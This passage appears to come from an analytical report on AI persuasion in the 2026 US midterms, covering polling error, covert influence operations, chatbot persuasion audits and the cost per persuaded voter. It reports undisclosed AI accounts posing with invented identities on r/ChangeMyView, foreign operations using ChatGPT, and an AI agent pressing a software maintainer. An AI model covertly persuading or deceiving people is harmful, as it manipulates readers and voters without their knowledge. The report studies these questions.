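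Polls are too inaccurate to detect a small effect of AI adverts on votes. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points in races with nearly complete counts. The typical miss since 1998 has been 2.8 points in either direction. If AI adverts had won Republicans half a point, the miss without them would have been 4.0 points, and nobody could have detected that difference from the polls.

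Most of the polling error also has a known cause. Morris finds that pollsters reached a fairly representative group of people but guessed wrongly which of them would vote. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) also discusses a surge of new and infrequent voters. Among people who said they would definitely vote, Morris's September and October polls had Democrats ahead by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14.

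Timing weakens the argument further. Campaigns had spent $137 million of the $187 million by mid-October, so the final polls would already have reflected most of any effect those adverts had. An AI campaign that persuaded voters early would likewise produce no gap between the final polls and the result.

The same data could mislead someone looking for an AI effect. In Morris's final poll, 9% of the 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House. On election day, 7% of Trump voters did. The two-point difference is within the poll's margin of error, but it could be mistaken for late persuasion by Republican adverts. If pollsters had misjudged turnout in the other direction, Republicans would have beaten their polls, and people might have wrongly credited AI.

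### Influence operations

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and no reason to tell voters that they use AI. Since 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of covert operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first account scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

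Replying from unknown accounts may be the hardest way to find an audience. If an operator instead used ChatGPT to write articles for a news site where people had already built a readership, the articles would gain some of the site's credibility, and the operator would not have to win people over one reply at a time.

Even visible success would be hard to interpret. If an official denied one of the site's claims, that would show the claim had become hard to ignore, but not how many people believed it. The denial might also spread the claim further.

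OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. It can also observe the accounts on its own product far better than it can observe readers' opinions. Its reports are therefore good evidence that governments try to persuade people with AI and that many attempts attract few readers, but they are poor evidence about the best attempts.

Tadepalli adds that he sees plenty of bots on social media but no sign that they persuade anyone. The bots he recognises are probably the bad ones. According to the Zurich abstract, no r/ChangeMyView user raised concerns during the trial that AI might be writing the comments, and some of those comments earned deltas.

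The UK AI Security Institute has also reported that an AI agent tried to persuade the real maintainer of a software project, but one case cannot show how often such attempts happen or succeed.

### Ordinary conversations

People also start conversations with AI themselves, and a chatbot may influence them without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra examined how often chatbots use persuasive language. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or upset. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade in some conversations and only to reply in others.

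Another AI then looked for 40 persuasive techniques. When the chatbots had no instructions to persuade, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it labelled (99.96%) contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

| Technique | Chatbot replies | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 40 | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |
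| Framing (stressing some aspects of a matter) | 34.3% | about 5% |

The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques includes logic, evidence and encouragement. A chatbot that explains why the sky is blue would count as using persuasion. Chatbot replies also tend to be long. If each stretch of text as long as a Reddit comment independently had a 63.4% chance of containing a technique, a reply five times as long would have a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. Length may therefore explain much of the gap between chatbots and Reddit comments.

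People relied more on fear or guilt and on personal testimony, while chatbots relied on reasons and evidence. In the mental health conversations, 53.1% of chatbot replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. The chatbots' use of reasons and evidence matches the experiments in which AI persuaded mainly by giving specific information, and suggests that models write this way by default. By this report's definition, most of this persuasion is not manipulation, since the reader can inspect the reasons.

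The audit shows what a person is likely to read when asking a chatbot for advice. A resident who asks whether closing main streets hurts shops will probably get an organised argument, and may take it for a neutral summary even if the model has stressed one side. The audit cannot show whether anyone would have changed their mind, because no human took part in the simulated conversations.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

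Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that AI conversation costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for conventional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,300 to 20,800 voters with AI instead of 10,000. That could decide a close race, but it is hardly mass control.

The saving is modest because AI makes conversations cheaper but doesn't make people easier to reach. For example, using the midterm reply rates and invented prices, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters at 3 cents each spends $3,000. At a reply rate of 1.7%, 1,700 people answer, and if 10–20% of them stay, the chatbot has 170 to 340 long conversations. At 10 cents each, these cost $17 to $34, so about 99% of the money is spent on sending the texts.

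If one in ten of those who stay changes their vote, the campaign gains 17 to 34 votes at roughly $89 to $177 each. If computing were free, each vote would cost only a dollar less. A chatbot that persuaded two in ten would halve the cost per vote, and doubling the reply rate would lower it by almost as much. A more persuasive chatbot is therefore worth a great deal even when almost all the money goes to reaching people, because more of the conversations the campaign pays for change a vote.

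Fading effects raise the cost of winning a vote. Persuading a voter in September costs the same whether or not she changes her mind back by November, and reminding her means getting her attention again.

### Why experiments and elections look so different

Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. A door-to-door canvasser, by contrast, has to keep people from closing the door. Simon agrees that persuasiveness is the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

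AI could be as persuasive in conversation as the experiments found and still have no visible effect on an election result, because so few voters talk to it for long. If, as in the midterm figures, 1.7% of voters reply and 10–20% of those stay, between 0.17% and 0.34% of the people a campaign contacts have a long conversation. Suppose the AI moves each of them by 13 points, roughly its immediate effect in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, and does not affect anyone else. The average shift among everyone contacted is then between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

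A campaign could test this by randomising people after they reply. If 13 points meant 13 extra votes per 100 people who stayed in the conversation, and none from anyone else, the campaign would need between about 6,000 and 23,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it randomised everyone it texted, it would need at least 20 million in each group. So far, the public evidence from the midterms consists of spending totals, reply rates and interviews.

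Linch reaches a similar conclusion, placing present AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader, such as a salesperson or diplomat. Experiments alone would suggest professional level or better, but he gives more weight to the small effects he sees outside them. He and Simon disagree partly because they define persuasive skill differently. Linch includes seizing attention and building relationships, so he would consider an AI that argues brilliantly to people who ignore it a mediocre persuader, while Simon would consider it a skilled one.

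People who expect AI to have more influence can reply that hardly anyone has used it properly yet. Most of the midterm money bought videos, and AI texting was still a small business. Convos, which sells it, told NPR in July that it wanted over 100 campaigns as clients that year and had about half that many. Low uptake explains why AI had little visible effect on the midterms, even if the technology is not weak. However, this explanation becomes less convincing with each election in which campaigns have access to the same models and gain no obvious advantage from them.

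Successes may also be hidden. Santalucia told NPR that candidates do not want to reveal their "secret sauce" and are unsure how the public would react to AI texting. The Zurich researchers' accounts went unnoticed until the researchers disclosed them. But secrecy could hide many small successes more easily than a few enormous ones. A company that could prove large gains would have a strong reason to advertise them, even without naming the client, and the companies that spoke to NPR talked about replies and conversations instead of votes.

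The other reply is that both researchers and campaigns do not use the models as effectively as they could. Linch points out that OpenAI's test placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from r/ChangeMyView, whereas the Zurich accounts reached the 98th on the forum itself. The Zurich replies could include invented identities and were selected from 16 drafts, so better use of the models may well have contributed to the higher ranking.

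The two percentiles measure different things, though. OpenAI ranked single replies, while the Zurich researchers ranked the AI's average success against each user's average, and averages vary less than single replies do. Suppose each person's replies vary in quality around that person's average with a standard deviation of 1, and these averages vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. An AI whose replies were always 0.86 better than the overall human average would beat 78% of individual replies but 96% of individual people. Most of the gap between the two results could therefore exist even if the AI had not improved.

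The argument about attention is weakest for chatbots that people already consult. A campaign has to pay to message the resident, but nobody has to win her attention when she opens an assistant and asks it about the street. The assistant's influence seems to depend on what she asked for. Kalla's chatbot inserted political arguments into unrelated chats for eight weeks and barely persuaded anyone, whereas the biased bookseller steered about half of the readers who asked it to help them choose. A question about how to vote on parking falls somewhere between these cases, and the assistant's owner could influence the answer without texting her.
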